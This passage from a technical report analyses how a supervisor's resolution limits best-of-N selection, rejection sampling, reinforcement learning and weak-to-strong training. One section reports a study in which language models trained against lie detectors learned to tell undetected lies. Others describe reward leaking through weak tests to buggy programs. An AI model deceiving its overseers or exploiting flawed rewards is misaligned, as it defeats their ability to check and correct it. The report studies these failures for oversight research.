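When N is 2, this simplifies to π² + 2π(1 − π) × AUC. The chosen output is good if both outputs are good, or if only one is good and the supervisor picks it, and AUC is the probability of picking the good one. With a base rate of 30%, best-of-two has an accuracy of 48% with A and 50% with B. At a given base rate, accuracy depends only on AUC when choosing between two outputs, and on the slope at the corner when choosing among very many.

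Dorner and colleagues also proved that rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of draws if the ROC curve is concave. A concave curve never gets steeper from left to right, so a higher score always indicates a greater chance that the output is good. In that case, drawing more outputs never reduces accuracy. But best-of-N has practical advantages, because the developer knows in advance how many outputs to generate and can generate them all at once.

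### Why small budgets do not predict large ones

Dorner and colleagues proved that, without further knowledge of the ROC curve, a developer can't predict accuracy at large sample sizes by extending the trend from small ones. Accuracy with few samples depends on the top right of the curve, where the supervisor accepts almost everything, while accuracy with many samples depends on the bottom left. The shape of one end barely constrains the other. Whatever accuracy a developer has observed up to some budget, some supervisors would match those results and eventually reach 100% accuracy, while others would match them and eventually fall to 0%. Even if the curve is concave and accuracy is still rising, further sampling could lead to perfect accuracy or to no improvement.

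They tested their theory on GSM8K and MATH500, two sets of math questions. For a few GSM8K questions, Qwen and Llama models generated 1,000 answers, and models from the same families rated each answer from 0 to 10. The researchers estimated ROC curves from the ratings and used them to predict the accuracy of both selection methods. The predictions closely matched the results of repeatedly drawing from the 1,000 answers. On one question where the relative error was noticeable, the absolute error was under one percentage point. This is good evidence that the formulas apply to real judges, whose scores are less smooth than the theory assumes, but weaker evidence that a developer could forecast results, because the researchers used the same answers to estimate the curves and test the predictions.

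On one of these questions, best-of-N accuracy was almost identical for different judges up to three samples and then diverged. The same pattern appeared across the whole GSM8K test set, with Qwen3-1.7B generating the answers. Qwen3-4B and the much larger Qwen3-32B were equally good judges with few samples, but a noticeable gap opened with more. A developer who compared them using only a few samples would have seen no reason to pay for the larger one. On both question sets, rejection sampling did better than best-of-N for the same number of samples, but the advantage disappeared as the number grew.

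### What the bell curves add

Signal detection theory predicts the shape of the ROC curve in the corner that small budgets leave unexplored. Suppose the bell curves for good and bad outputs are equally wide. At x standard deviations above the midpoint between them, the good curve is e^(d′x) times as high as the bad one. This ratio is the slope of the ROC curve, and it grows without limit as x increases for any d′ above zero, so the ROC curve is vertical at the corner. With enough selection, even a supervisor that can barely tell good from bad would choose good outputs almost every time.

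In practice, rejection sampling may need an impossibly large number of draws. The table shows the average number needed to raise accuracy from 30% to 95%, if the bell-curve assumption holds exactly.

| d' | Average draws for 95% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 10 trillion |
| 1.0 | about 2,700 |
| 1.99 (A) | about 10 |
| 2.82 (B) | about 4 |

So under this model, low resolution caps accuracy for any realistic budget, though not in theory. The first row also depends on the bell curve keeping its shape more than seven standard deviations above the mean of the bad outputs, where nobody could check it.

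If the curves have different widths, the wider one is always higher far enough out, wherever its mean is. *On the Binormal Predictive Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve* gives the general formula for the ROC curve, which in terms of acceptance is:

T = Φ(a + s × z(F))

Here s is the spread of impressions of bad outputs divided by the spread for good ones, and a is the distance between the two means divided by the spread for good outputs. The next table shows what share of accepted outputs are good as a supervisor gets stricter. It compares three supervisors with the same AUC as A, 0.92, when 30% of all outputs are good.

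| False acceptance rate | Equal spread | Bad outputs vary 1.5 times as much | Good outputs vary 1.5 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 69% | 70% | 69% |
| 1% | 94% | 88% | 96% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 88% | 99% |
| 0.001% | over 99% | 71% | over 99% |
| 0.0001% | over 99% | 48% | over 99% |

The three have nearly the same accuracy in the first row. As selection gets heavier, two of them approach perfect accuracy, while the third eventually becomes less accurate than it was under lenient selection. Its accuracy would keep falling towards zero if selection became heavier still.

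Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, reached the same conclusions for best-of-N by comparing the highest score among the good outputs with the highest among the bad ones. When good outputs have the higher average score but bad ones vary more, accuracy rises at first and later falls. They estimate that the best bad output catches up with the best good one at about this number of samples:

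n* = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

For the supervisor in the third column, n* is about 380,000, which would be much too late to stop. With rejection sampling, this supervisor's accuracy peaks at about 89% when it takes roughly 50 to 80 draws to find an acceptable output, and falls to about 54% by 380,000 draws. Yano and colleagues note that n* is not the number of samples that maximizes accuracy.

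They also propose estimating n* without an answer key by fitting two bell curves to the scores and assuming the one with the higher mean represents good outputs. Like other methods without an answer key, this one can measure polish instead of quality.

It is unclear how often impressions of bad outputs vary more than impressions of good ones. In the earlier study of three small language models judging their own answers, impressions of correct answers varied more in every condition, which is the favorable case. In medical imaging, the unfavorable case would show up as a "hook", where the lower left of the ROC curve dips below the diagonal. *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters* cites Pan and Metz's observation that hooks do not appear in curves fitted to reliable datasets, which suggests that real ROC curves don't have them. But a small hook would hardly matter to radiologists, because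 they do not select the single most convincing scan out of thousands. Dorner and colleagues found that the ROC curve of one of their judges, Llama-3.2-3B, was not fully concave.

So neither AUC nor d' can determine how far selection can go. A developer would have to measure T/F directly at very strict settings, which requires a large answer key. At a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, a test with 1,000 bad outputs would produce one false acceptance on average, far too few for a reliable estimate.

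### Best-of-N with real judges and tests

Rejection sampling can go on forever, but real budgets run out. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a developer who draws N outputs, submits one of the accepted outputs at random, and fails if there are none. If s is now the share of all outputs that the supervisor accepts, Tπ + F(1 − π), the chance of success on a single task is:

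success = (Tπ / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor is the accuracy of accepted outputs, and the second is the chance that the supervisor accepts at least one. With a base rate of 30%, A gives these results:

| Outputs drawn | Chance that at least one is good | Chance of submitting a good one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 25% |
| 2 | 51% | 41% |
| 4 | 76% | 58% |
| 8 | 94% | 67% |
| 16 | over 99% | 69% |

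By 16 draws, a good output is almost always available, and the supervisor is nearly the only limit on the system's performance. With one draw, supervision makes results worse because A sometimes rejects a good output and there is no replacement. Iyengar found a real example among AI agents fixing software bugs. When each agent had one attempt, submitting only patches that a language model rated at least 50% likely to be correct cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%.

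A model can produce correct answers to far more problems than a selection method gets right. Given enough attempts, Llama-3-8B produced at least one correct answer to 98% of 128 math problems. Picking its most common answer, a simple method that needs no separate judge, was right on only about 43%.

But the supervisor isn't always what limits success, since even a better one can't select a good output that the generator didn't produce. Llama-3-8B solved these problems 27% of the time on average. If they had all been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have produced a correct answer to 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

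Iyengar also considered submitting the output with the highest score. As N grows, the success rate then approaches the share of top-scoring outputs that are good, rather than the share of all accepted outputs that are good. In released data for Weaver, a system that combines the scores of many judges, the top-scoring answer on MATH-500 was correct 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% when language-model judges accepted or rejected answers. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the top-scoring answer was correct only about 43% of the time, while one call to a judge achieved 46–49%. Weaver therefore had good resolution at the top of its scale on MATH-500 but not on GPQA.

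A majority vote among judges changes the limit only if it changes T/F, the ratio of the true to the false acceptance rate. On MATH-500, going from one judge call to a majority of nine raised the true acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% and the false acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4%, so T/F fell slightly. A third of the wrong answers had fooled at least six of the eight judges, and voting cannot correct mistakes that most judges make. On GPQA, the majority of nine cut the false acceptance rate by a quarter and improved success with 64 candidate answers by 4.8 percentage points.

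Iyengar's estimates also show that figures pooled across questions can mislead. On the software tasks, the judge's AUC was 0.79 across all patches but 0.75 between patches for the same task, because the judge tended to give higher scores on easier tasks. Best-of-N compares outputs for one task, so the lower figure applies.

### From selection to reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model generates outputs, a supervisor scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Suppose accepted outputs earn a reward of 1 and rejected ones earn 0, and let b be the weight of the penalty. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each accepted output by e^(1/b), then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1.

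Dorner and colleagues proved that as b approaches zero, this solution converges to rejection sampling, which removes rejected outputs and keeps accepted outputs in their original proportions. With A and a base rate of 30%, accuracy is 45% when b is 1, 57% when b is 0.5, and approaches 69% as b approaches zero. If A accepts a bad output, it gets the same reward as a good one, so training does not select against it.

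This result concerns the ideal solution, which actual training may not reach. Training changes parameters that affect many outputs at once, so it could also change the proportion of good outputs among those the supervisor accepts.

*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) studies sampling with a strict limit on how far the results may move from the original model. The limit is on how many times more likely the selected outputs have become, on average, so a limit of 1 allows no change. With a base rate of 30% and a limit of 2, a perfect supervisor could raise accuracy to 76%, but supervisor A could raise it only to 60%. At a limit of about 3.3, a perfect supervisor reaches 100% and A reaches 69%, and loosening the limit further changes neither number.

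The shortfall compared with a perfect supervisor therefore grows from 0 to 16 to 31 percentage points. Mukherjee and colleagues describe three regimes: the shortfall grows at first, then may shrink if the supervisor is good enough, and finally stays constant. In the last regime, it is

shortfall = (1 − π) × (1 − π(T − F)/s)

where s is again the share of outputs that the supervisor accepts. Subtracting this from 1 gives the accuracy formula again. Experiments with Qwen models of 1.7 and 14 billion parameters followed the predicted curves.

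### Random mistakes and fixed mistakes

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) reach a much more optimistic conclusion about reinforcement learning in *Rate or Fate?*. In their model, bad outputs eventually disappear whenever T is greater than F, and a less accurate supervisor only slows this down. If T equals F, nothing improves on average, and if T is smaller than F, bad outputs take over. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to write Python code while adding random errors to its rewards, and its accuracy rose or fell as they had predicted.

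The two results differ because they rest on different assumptions about the supervisor's mistakes. Rad and colleagues assume that the supervisor errs at random each time it scores an output. A bad output then receives an average reward of 0.16 from A, while a good one receives 0.84, so training favors the good one. Dorner and colleagues assume that the supervisor always gives the same output the same score. Most bad outputs then receive no reward, but 16% of them receive the full reward every time. With A and a base rate of 30%, accuracy would approach 100% under the first assumption and 69% under the second.

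Real supervisors make both random and systematic mistakes. A tired reviewer who misses an error on Monday may catch it on Tuesday, but a test suite that doesn't cover a bug will miss it every time. Measuring how often a supervisor changes its verdict on the same output would help show how much of its false acceptance rate is random.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested reinforcement learning with the natural mistakes of weak software tests instead of artificial random ones. The share of wrongly accepted programs drifted downward in one of the three model families, as Rad and colleagues would predict, but stayed flat in the other two, even in a follow-up that trained for twice as long. We would expect a flat share if the mistakes were fixed, but the study could have missed a slow decline, and it treats the question as open. It also found that close to half of the reward that leaked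 through the weak tests went to programs with real bugs, even though the models' overall results looked acceptable.

### Lie detectors and the honesty of trained models

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety research organization FAR.AI, tests how the quality of a lie detector affects the honesty of a model trained with its help. The experiments used pairs of responses to the same question, one truthful and one deceptive. The detector was a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations. A trusted labeler judged the responses that the detector flagged, and a cheap labeler judged the rest. A reward model trained on these labels then supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning.

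Both labelers were simulated. The cheap one represented a person or model that plausible lies can fool. It chose the lie over the truthful response 73% of the time when the detector missed the lie, and 12% of the time when the detector flagged it. The paper counts a flagged lie as a true positive, so its "true positive rate" of 99% is a false acceptance rate of 1% in this report's terms.

At that false acceptance rate, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters still gave undetected deceptive responses 34% of the time after training, and one with 405 billion parameters did so 14% of the time. The detectors had an AUC above 0.98 for every model, so even excellent average resolution did not guarantee an honest model.

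The labels were mostly right. Calculating from the simulated preferences, they favored the lie in about 13% of pairs when the detector missed 1% of lies, and in about 36% when it missed 40%. But among pairs with a missed lie, the labels favored the lie 73% of the time, regardless of the miss rate. A reward model that learns to recognize the lies the detector misses will score them highly, and training will then favor them even if they were rare in the original data.

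Hollinsworth and colleagues found evidence for this chain of effects. They measured the chance that each reward model scored an undetected lie above an honest response. This chance was lower when the detector missed fewer lies, and it correlated with how often the trained model told undetected lies (0.52 to 0.87 for Llama models and 0.73 to 0.94 for Qwen models).

How deceptive the model was before reinforcement learning also mattered. In 12 of 14 groups of experiments, the effect of this initial deceptiveness did not differ significantly from that of the reward model. This fits the accuracy formula, in which the result depends on the base rate as well as on the supervisor. It also helps explain why larger models, which were less deceptive to begin with, ended up more honest at the same false acceptance rate.

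Detectors had worse resolution when they were trained on data that differed from the task's. Hollinsworth and colleagues report these rates of wrongly flagging honest responses at a false acceptance rate of 10%. The d' values are calculated from them.

| Model and detector's training data | Honest responses flagged | d' |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, same kind of data as the task | 0.3% | 4.0 |
| Llama, other data | 3.7% to 14% | 3.1 to 2.4 |
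| Qwen, same kind of data as the task | 1.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen, other data | 43% to 67% | 1.5 to 0.8 |

Yet models trained with these worse detectors were about as honest as the others. The researchers had kept the false acceptance rate fixed, so the loss of resolution led to more false rejections. In the standard version of the method, the trusted labeler reviews every flagged response, including the honest ones. Poor resolution then mainly makes oversight more expensive, because the labeler has to check more responses.

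A cheaper version has no trusted labeler and penalizes every flagged response. It worked about as well as the standard version, even in a test where the detector flagged up to roughly half of the honest responses. FAR.AI is more cautious in its summary and says the two versions perform alike only if false rejections are rare. The researchers did not measure how training affected the models' broader capabilities, so penalizing that many honest responses could have done harm that the deception rate does not measure.

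## The case that a strong student can outgrow a weak supervisor

When a developer selects outputs by a supervisor's scores, the supervisor's mistakes directly affect which outputs are selected. A student, meaning a model trained on the supervisor's labels, may not repeat those mistakes. It has to learn a rule that fits thousands of labels, and the true rule may be easier to learn than one that reproduces every mistake, especially if the student already understands the task. The student can then become more accurate than the labels it learned from.

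### The original experiments

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI. They wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and used small models as stand-ins for the people. The design has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples. This is the weak supervisor.
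2. Train a large model on the small model's labels. This is the student.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

In one experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time. A newer vision model reached 74.9% when trained on correct labels and 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels. With AlexNet's labels, it recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between AlexNet's accuracy and its own accuracy with correct labels, or 42%.

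Most of the experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about 10 million times as much computing power to train as the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size |
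| Reward modeling for ChatGPT | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% |

Reward modeling means predicting which of two replies people prefer. It is the closest of the three tasks to what a supervisor does, and it had the weakest results.

Burns and colleagues often improved on ordinary training. On the language questions, they rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. For reward modeling, they first trained the student on the conversations without any preference labels, then stopped the main training when accuracy peaked. Together, these steps brought the results close to those on the other tasks, but finding the peak required correct labels.

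"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also warns that its experiments may be too easy. The language models had already seen people do these tasks well in the human writing they were trained on. Nobody could provide such examples for a task beyond human ability. The AlexNet result is some reassurance, because the newer vision model had learned from images without any labels.

### Errors that average out and errors that the student copies

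Suppose a supervisor mislabels each output with probability η (eta), and nothing about an output predicts whether its label is wrong. The student might learn a right rule or a wrong one. On outputs where the two rules disagree, the right rule matches a share 1 − η of the labels and the wrong rule matches a share η. The right rule therefore leads by 1 − 2η, compared with 1 if the labels were perfect.

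As long as η is below one half, the lead favors the right rule, and enough labels will distinguish it from chance. Chance fluctuations in an average shrink with the square root of the number of labels, so the student needs roughly 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many labels as it would if they were perfect. Supervisor A mislabels 16% of outputs, so the factor is 1/0.68², or about 2.2. The table gives the factor for supervisors with their line at the midpoint.

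| d' | Outputs mislabeled | Labels needed, relative to perfect ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 26 times |
| 1.0 | 31% | 6.8 times |
| 1.99 (A) | 16% | 2.2 times |
| 2.82 (B, with its line moved) | 8% | 1.4 times |

Under these conditions, a supervisor's low resolution increases the number of labels needed to train a good student but does not limit how good the student can become. Selecting outputs by rejection sampling with a supervisor whose d' is 0.5 would take about 10 trillion draws to reach 95% accuracy, whereas training a student with that supervisor would take only 26 times as many labels as training with a perfect one.

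"Random" here means the student cannot predict the errors. A supervisor might give the same wrong verdict on an output every time, which would limit rejection sampling. But its mistakes will still average out in training if they follow no pattern the student can detect and the student does not memorize individual labels.

Errors that follow a pattern do not average out. If all the wrong labels are on the longest outputs, a student can fit the data perfectly by learning to reverse its judgment on long outputs, and more data will only reinforce this exception.

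Burns and colleagues compared the two kinds of error. In one experiment, the supervisor was a simple classifier that used some of a language model's internal features, and the student was a classifier that used all of them, so the student could copy the supervisor exactly. The student was barely more accurate than the supervisor. When they replaced the supervisor's labels with equally accurate ones whose errors were random, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

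In an extreme test, the researchers added the supervisor's opinion to the end of every question, so the student could copy the supervisor just by repeating it. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to 5% with the reward for confidence.

The errors of real weak models fell between these extremes. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, which favors the optimistic view. But when the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell as it began to learn the supervisor's errors, even within a single pass through the data. Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at imitating people, so those models may copy human errors more easily than today's students copy the errors of small models.

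### How much the student gains

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derived a formula for the student's improvement. It applies to students that predict a number, such as a quality score, and it measures error as the average squared difference from the true value. The "misfit" is the average squared difference between the trained student's predictions and the supervisor's labels. Under certain conditions,

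student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

If the supervisor's error is 5 and the misfit between the student's answers and the supervisor's labels is 2, the student's error is at most 3. A student that reproduced the labels exactly would have no misfit, so the upper limit on its error would be 5, the same as the supervisor's error.

The proof treats each possible scoring rule as a point, with the squared distance between two points equal to the average squared difference between the two rules' scores. The rules that the student can learn form a region, and training takes the student to the point in that region closest to the supervisor. The proof assumes that the true rule is also in the region and that the region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

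The supervisor, the student and the truth form a triangle whose angle at the student is at least 90 degrees. If the angle were smaller, moving the student slightly toward the truth would bring it closer to the supervisor, but the student is already at the closest point. In such a triangle, the square of the side opposite that angle is at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides. That side runs from the supervisor to the truth, so the supervisor's error is at least the student's error plus the misfit.

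In experiments with artificial data and with three datasets of molecular properties, the gain was close to the misfit. Charikar and colleagues suggest choosing the supervisor whose error minus misfit is lowest. On one of the molecular datasets, this rule picked the best of eight supervisors. The students' errors were all higher than the simple formula allows. The best student's error was 1.07, while the formula allows at most 0.90. A second version of the theorem allows for higher errors when the student cannot represent the truth exactly or has limited data.

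A large misfit is good news only if the student can represent the truth. When Charikar and colleagues had the strong model supervise the weak one instead, the misfit matched the amount of accuracy the student lost. A developer who sees only that the student and the supervisor disagree cannot tell which is closer to the truth.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to other measures of error, including the one developers usually use to train classifiers. This brings the result closer to accept-or-reject supervision. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on a classifier's error. It concludes that the student's main limits come from the weak supervisor and the training objective, and recommends not training the student for too long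 and using supervisors whose stated probabilities are accurate.

### Equally accurate supervisors can be worth different amounts

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, ask which supervisors a given student should learn from. In the simplest version of their model, the student can learn any weighted sum of a fixed set of features. A supervisor's error then splits into two parts. The student can represent one part with its features, and copies it. It cannot represent the other part, and filters it out. This gives

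student's error = floor + the part of the supervisor's error that the student copies

The floor is the error that would remain if the student were trained on perfect labels. It can be above zero because the student's features may not capture everything that matters. If the floor is zero, the student's gain equals the misfit, as in Charikar and colleagues' formula.

For example, one reviewer might overrate long answers, while another gives higher scores late in the day. A student that can see an answer's length but not the time of the review will copy the first reviewer's bias and filter out the second's. Li and Cai give a numerical example with two cases in which the supervisors are equally inaccurate:

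| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Error that the student copies | 1 | 4 |
| Error that the student filters out | 4 | 1 |
| Supervisors' total error | 5 | 5 |
| Floor | 2 | 2 |
| Student's error | 3 | 6 |

The student does better than its supervisors in the first case and worse in the second. A developer who knew only the total error and the floor could not tell which case to expect. Even if the developer also knew how strongly the supervisors' errors were correlated, the student's error could be anywhere from 2 to 7.

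Choosing the most accurate supervisor can therefore be a serious mistake. Suppose one supervisor has an error of 1, all of which the student copies, and another has an error of 4.1, of which the student copies only 0.1. The first is much more accurate, but it adds ten times as much to the student's error. Li and Cai prove that this ratio can be arbitrarily large when a developer weights several supervisors by their own errors instead of by what the student will copy.

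### Why unlabeled data cannot settle the question

Li and Cai prove that training many students and comparing their predictions is not enough for a developer to work out which errors a student copies, even with unlimited unlabeled data. Their proof describes two worlds that look identical to the developer but require opposite decisions.

Each output has three independent features, u, z and v, and each feature is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The student can use u and z but not v. Supervisor 1 gives the score 2u + z + v, and supervisor 2 gives −2u + z − v. Their students drop the v term and learn 2u + z and −2u + z. In one world the true quality is ½u + v, and in the other it is the exact reverse, −½u − v. The errors are:

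| | Quality is ½u + v | Quality is −½u − v |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |

With supervisor 1, training a student makes things worse in the first world and better in the second. The best mixture of the two supervisors is five parts supervisor 1 to three parts supervisor 2 in the first world, and three parts to five in the second. But the features, the supervisors' scores and the students' predictions are the same in both worlds. Without trusted labels, any method of deciding whether training helps must therefore be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

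A few trusted labels can resolve the ambiguity, because very little information is missing. Define the leftover as the supervisor's score minus the student's. For the students in Li and Cai's model,

gain = average squared supervisor score − average squared student score − 2 × average of (true quality × leftover)

The developer can calculate the first two terms without trusted labels, and needs such labels only to estimate the third. For supervisor 1, the first two terms are 6 and 5, and the leftover is v. The average of true quality times v is 1 in the first world and −1 in the second, so the gain is −1 in the first world and 3 in the second. Here a single error-free label would be enough to tell which world is the real one, because the product is always positive in the first and always negative in the second.

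Realistic cases take more labels. In one simulation, Li and Cai counted how many trusted labels it took to judge correctly whether training would help, for every supervisor at once and with 90% reliability. When all the supervisors had the same leftover, about 100 to 110 labels were enough, whether there were 2 supervisors or 256. When the leftovers were unrelated, the number rose from 175 labels for 2 supervisors to 749 for 256.

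Deciding how much weight to give each supervisor is a separate problem. With m supervisors and n trusted labels, imperfect weights add error at most proportional to (m − 1)/n, however many features the student has. Training the student on the trusted labels alone can require far more of them, because the student must then learn the whole rule from those labels. Weak supervisors are therefore most useful when trusted labels are few, the task is complex, and some mixture of the supervisors is close to the truth.

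These proofs cover only squared error and linear learners. A learner is linear if training it on a mixture of two supervisors' labels gives the same mixture of the students trained on each supervisor's labels alone. Training only the last layer of a network can meet this condition, but ordinary fine-tuning of a whole language model does not. Li and Cai used only synthetic data in their experiments, and they leave open how often accuracy is a misleading guide in practice. The warning about accuracy seems likely to apply more widely, since Burns and colleagues found with real language models that equally accurate labels could produce very different students.

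### Training only on labels that are probably right

A developer can also try to remove the supervisor's errors before training the student. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict whether each of a weak supervisor's answers was correct. The network reads the supervisor's internal activations at the end of each answer. It learns from questions with known answers and then, in most of the experiments, scores answers to a different set of questions in the same format. The student trains only on the highest-scoring answers.

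These are some of the results, as percentages of test questions answered correctly. In each row, training on correct labels used the same number of examples as the other methods.

| Task and models | Supervisor | Student before training | Trained on unfiltered labels | Trained on filtered labels | Trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, OLMo2 1B → 13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
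| General knowledge, Qwen3 0.6B → 14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Competition math, Qwen3 1.7B → 4B | 4.3 | 10.9 | 19.6 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
| Chess, Qwen3 0.6B → 14B | 6.9 | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess, OLMo2 1B → 13B | 28.5 | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

Filtered labels were often about as good as correct ones, though not for the larger OLMo2 models on chess. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure recovery from the student's accuracy before training, not from the supervisor's accuracy. By Burns and colleagues' measure, the 13B student in the first row would have recovered 81% of the gap before any training, because it was already more accurate than its supervisor. By Uzunoğlu and colleagues' measure, it recovered 12% of the possible improvement with unfiltered labels and 96% with filtered ones.

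At chess, students trained on filtered labels did better than students trained on correct ones. The filter tended to choose easier puzzles, which explained part of the gain for smaller students but not for larger ones. About 5% of the moves it kept differed from the official answers, and a chess engine often rated these moves as better. Replacing them with the official answers lowered the 14B student's score only from 44.1% to 43.6%, so the benefit came mostly from which puzzles the filter chose.

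The gains also accumulated when each student then supervised a larger one. A chain of Qwen3 models ending with the 14B model reached 48.2% on the chess puzzles, compared with 44.1% when the smallest model supervised the 14B model directly.

Resolution may still matter despite these results, because the filter supplies resolution of its own. Its AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.92 on general knowledge, the same as supervisor A's, and 0.91 on chess. On math it was 0.83 to 0.84, which corresponds to a d' of about 1.4. Of the labels it kept, 98% were correct for general knowledge and 95% for chess. In one math setting only 69% were correct, but the students still recovered over 90% of the possible improvement, which suggests they could tolerate many of the remaining errors.

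The filter also needs an answer key for similar questions, and it worked less well when the format changed, as from multiple-choice questions to chess. A developer who can check easy problems but not hard ones might be able to supply such a key. In the math experiments, the researchers trained the filter on a standard set of problems and tested the students on a harder competition.

*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model to check individual steps of reasoning about how switching off one gene affects another. Several automated methods label each step. To select labels without expert judgments of each step, the paper sorts them by whether the methods agree about the step and whether they also agree about similar steps. It reports competitive performance with fewer labeled steps. But an error that all the methods make across similar steps would pass both checks,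 and a student can easily learn such an error.

### Where training and refinement both fall short

Another approach, called label refinement, has the strong model correct the labels before it learns from them. The developer shows the model some of the weak supervisor's answers and has it write new ones. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) analyzes when refinement and ordinary training on weak labels would fail, even with unlimited data.

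One analysis treats a language model as a mixture of ways of answering, called concepts, such as personas. The strong model can already answer well in each persona but uses them in the wrong proportions. The weak supervisor's answers show which persona the developer wants, but they also contain the supervisor's own mistakes.

Ordinary training teaches the student both the persona and the mistakes. Refinement avoids most of the mistakes because the strong model writes the new answers itself, but the model must infer the right persona from the examples. If it inferred the wrong one 10% of the time, about 10% of the new labels would be in the wrong persona, and collecting more labels the same way would not change that share.

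Somerstep and colleagues prove that a third method would converge on the right answer under their assumptions. It identifies the concepts in both the strong model's and the weak supervisor's answers, matches them, and combines the strong model's version of each concept with the weak supervisor's proportions. They describe the method as idealized and say it may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

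One experiment tested a simple version of the method on a persona task, with GPT-4o-mini as the strong model and four smaller models as weak supervisors. This version groups the strong model's answers into clusters and trains the model on the cluster closest to the weak answers. The model learned the persona without losing accuracy. Ordinary training reduced its accuracy, while refinement preserved accuracy but did not fully transfer the persona. The task suits the method unusually well, because a persona is easy to separate from the content of an answer.

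This analysis is compatible with the more optimistic theorems because they assume different things about the student model. In Charikar and colleagues' work, the student improves on its supervisor because it fails to fit the supervisor's errors. In Somerstep and colleagues' work, the student can represent the errors as easily as the truth, so it learns both.

### Ranking supervisors by their students

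For training, d' is an incomplete way to rank supervisors because it counts all errors alike, whether or not a student will copy them. Suppose supervisor A mislabels 16% of outputs, 12 points at random and 4 points in a pattern that the student can learn. With enough labels, A's student will be wrong on only that 4%, which gives it a d' of 3.50 if its errors are balanced. Suppose B, with its line moved to the midpoint, mislabels 8% of outputs, all in a learnable pattern. B's student will copy every error and have the same d' as B, 2.82, so it will be worse than A's student even though B is the more discerning supervisor.

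The ranking can also change with the student. A stronger student may have features that let it detect a bias a weaker one would have filtered out. Li and Cai cite Goel and colleagues' evidence that students' gains depend on how well the supervisor complements the student, as well as on the supervisor's accuracy.

Strictness matters in training as well. Suppose a supervisor accepts 99% of good outputs and 60% of bad ones, at random within each group. Its d' is 2.07, slightly higher than A's. But a student that learns to give the more likely verdict will accept everything, because the supervisor accepts even bad outputs more often than not. The student's predicted probabilities of acceptance would still separate good outputs from bad, so the developer could fix this by accepting only outputs with a probability above, say, 80%.

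Measuring d' can still help in choosing a supervisor. In a simulation by Li and Cai, the rank correlation between supervisors' accuracy and their value to the student was 0.70 when the errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did. If two supervisors make similar kinds of errors, the one with the higher d' is probably the better teacher.

A more direct approach is to train a small student on each supervisor's labels and measure the students' d' on outputs with trusted labels. These students should resemble the model the developer plans to train, because a different student might copy different errors. If training them is impractical, the developer can calculate each supervisor's d' separately for each kind of error. A supervisor that is slightly unreliable on everything may be a safer source of labels than one that is excellent overall but nearly always accepts one recognizable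 kind of bad output.

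## The case that resolution can be increased at a cost

Supervisor A had a d' of 1.99 when it judged each output once, alone, with the evidence it had. A developer could average five of A's judgments of each output, give A better evidence, pass its doubtful cases to a stronger supervisor, or have another model point out possible flaws. Each of these procedures has its own true and false acceptance rates, and therefore its own d'. On this view, a developer whose supervisor has low resolution can still get higher resolution by spending more on supervision.

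### Averaging several judgments

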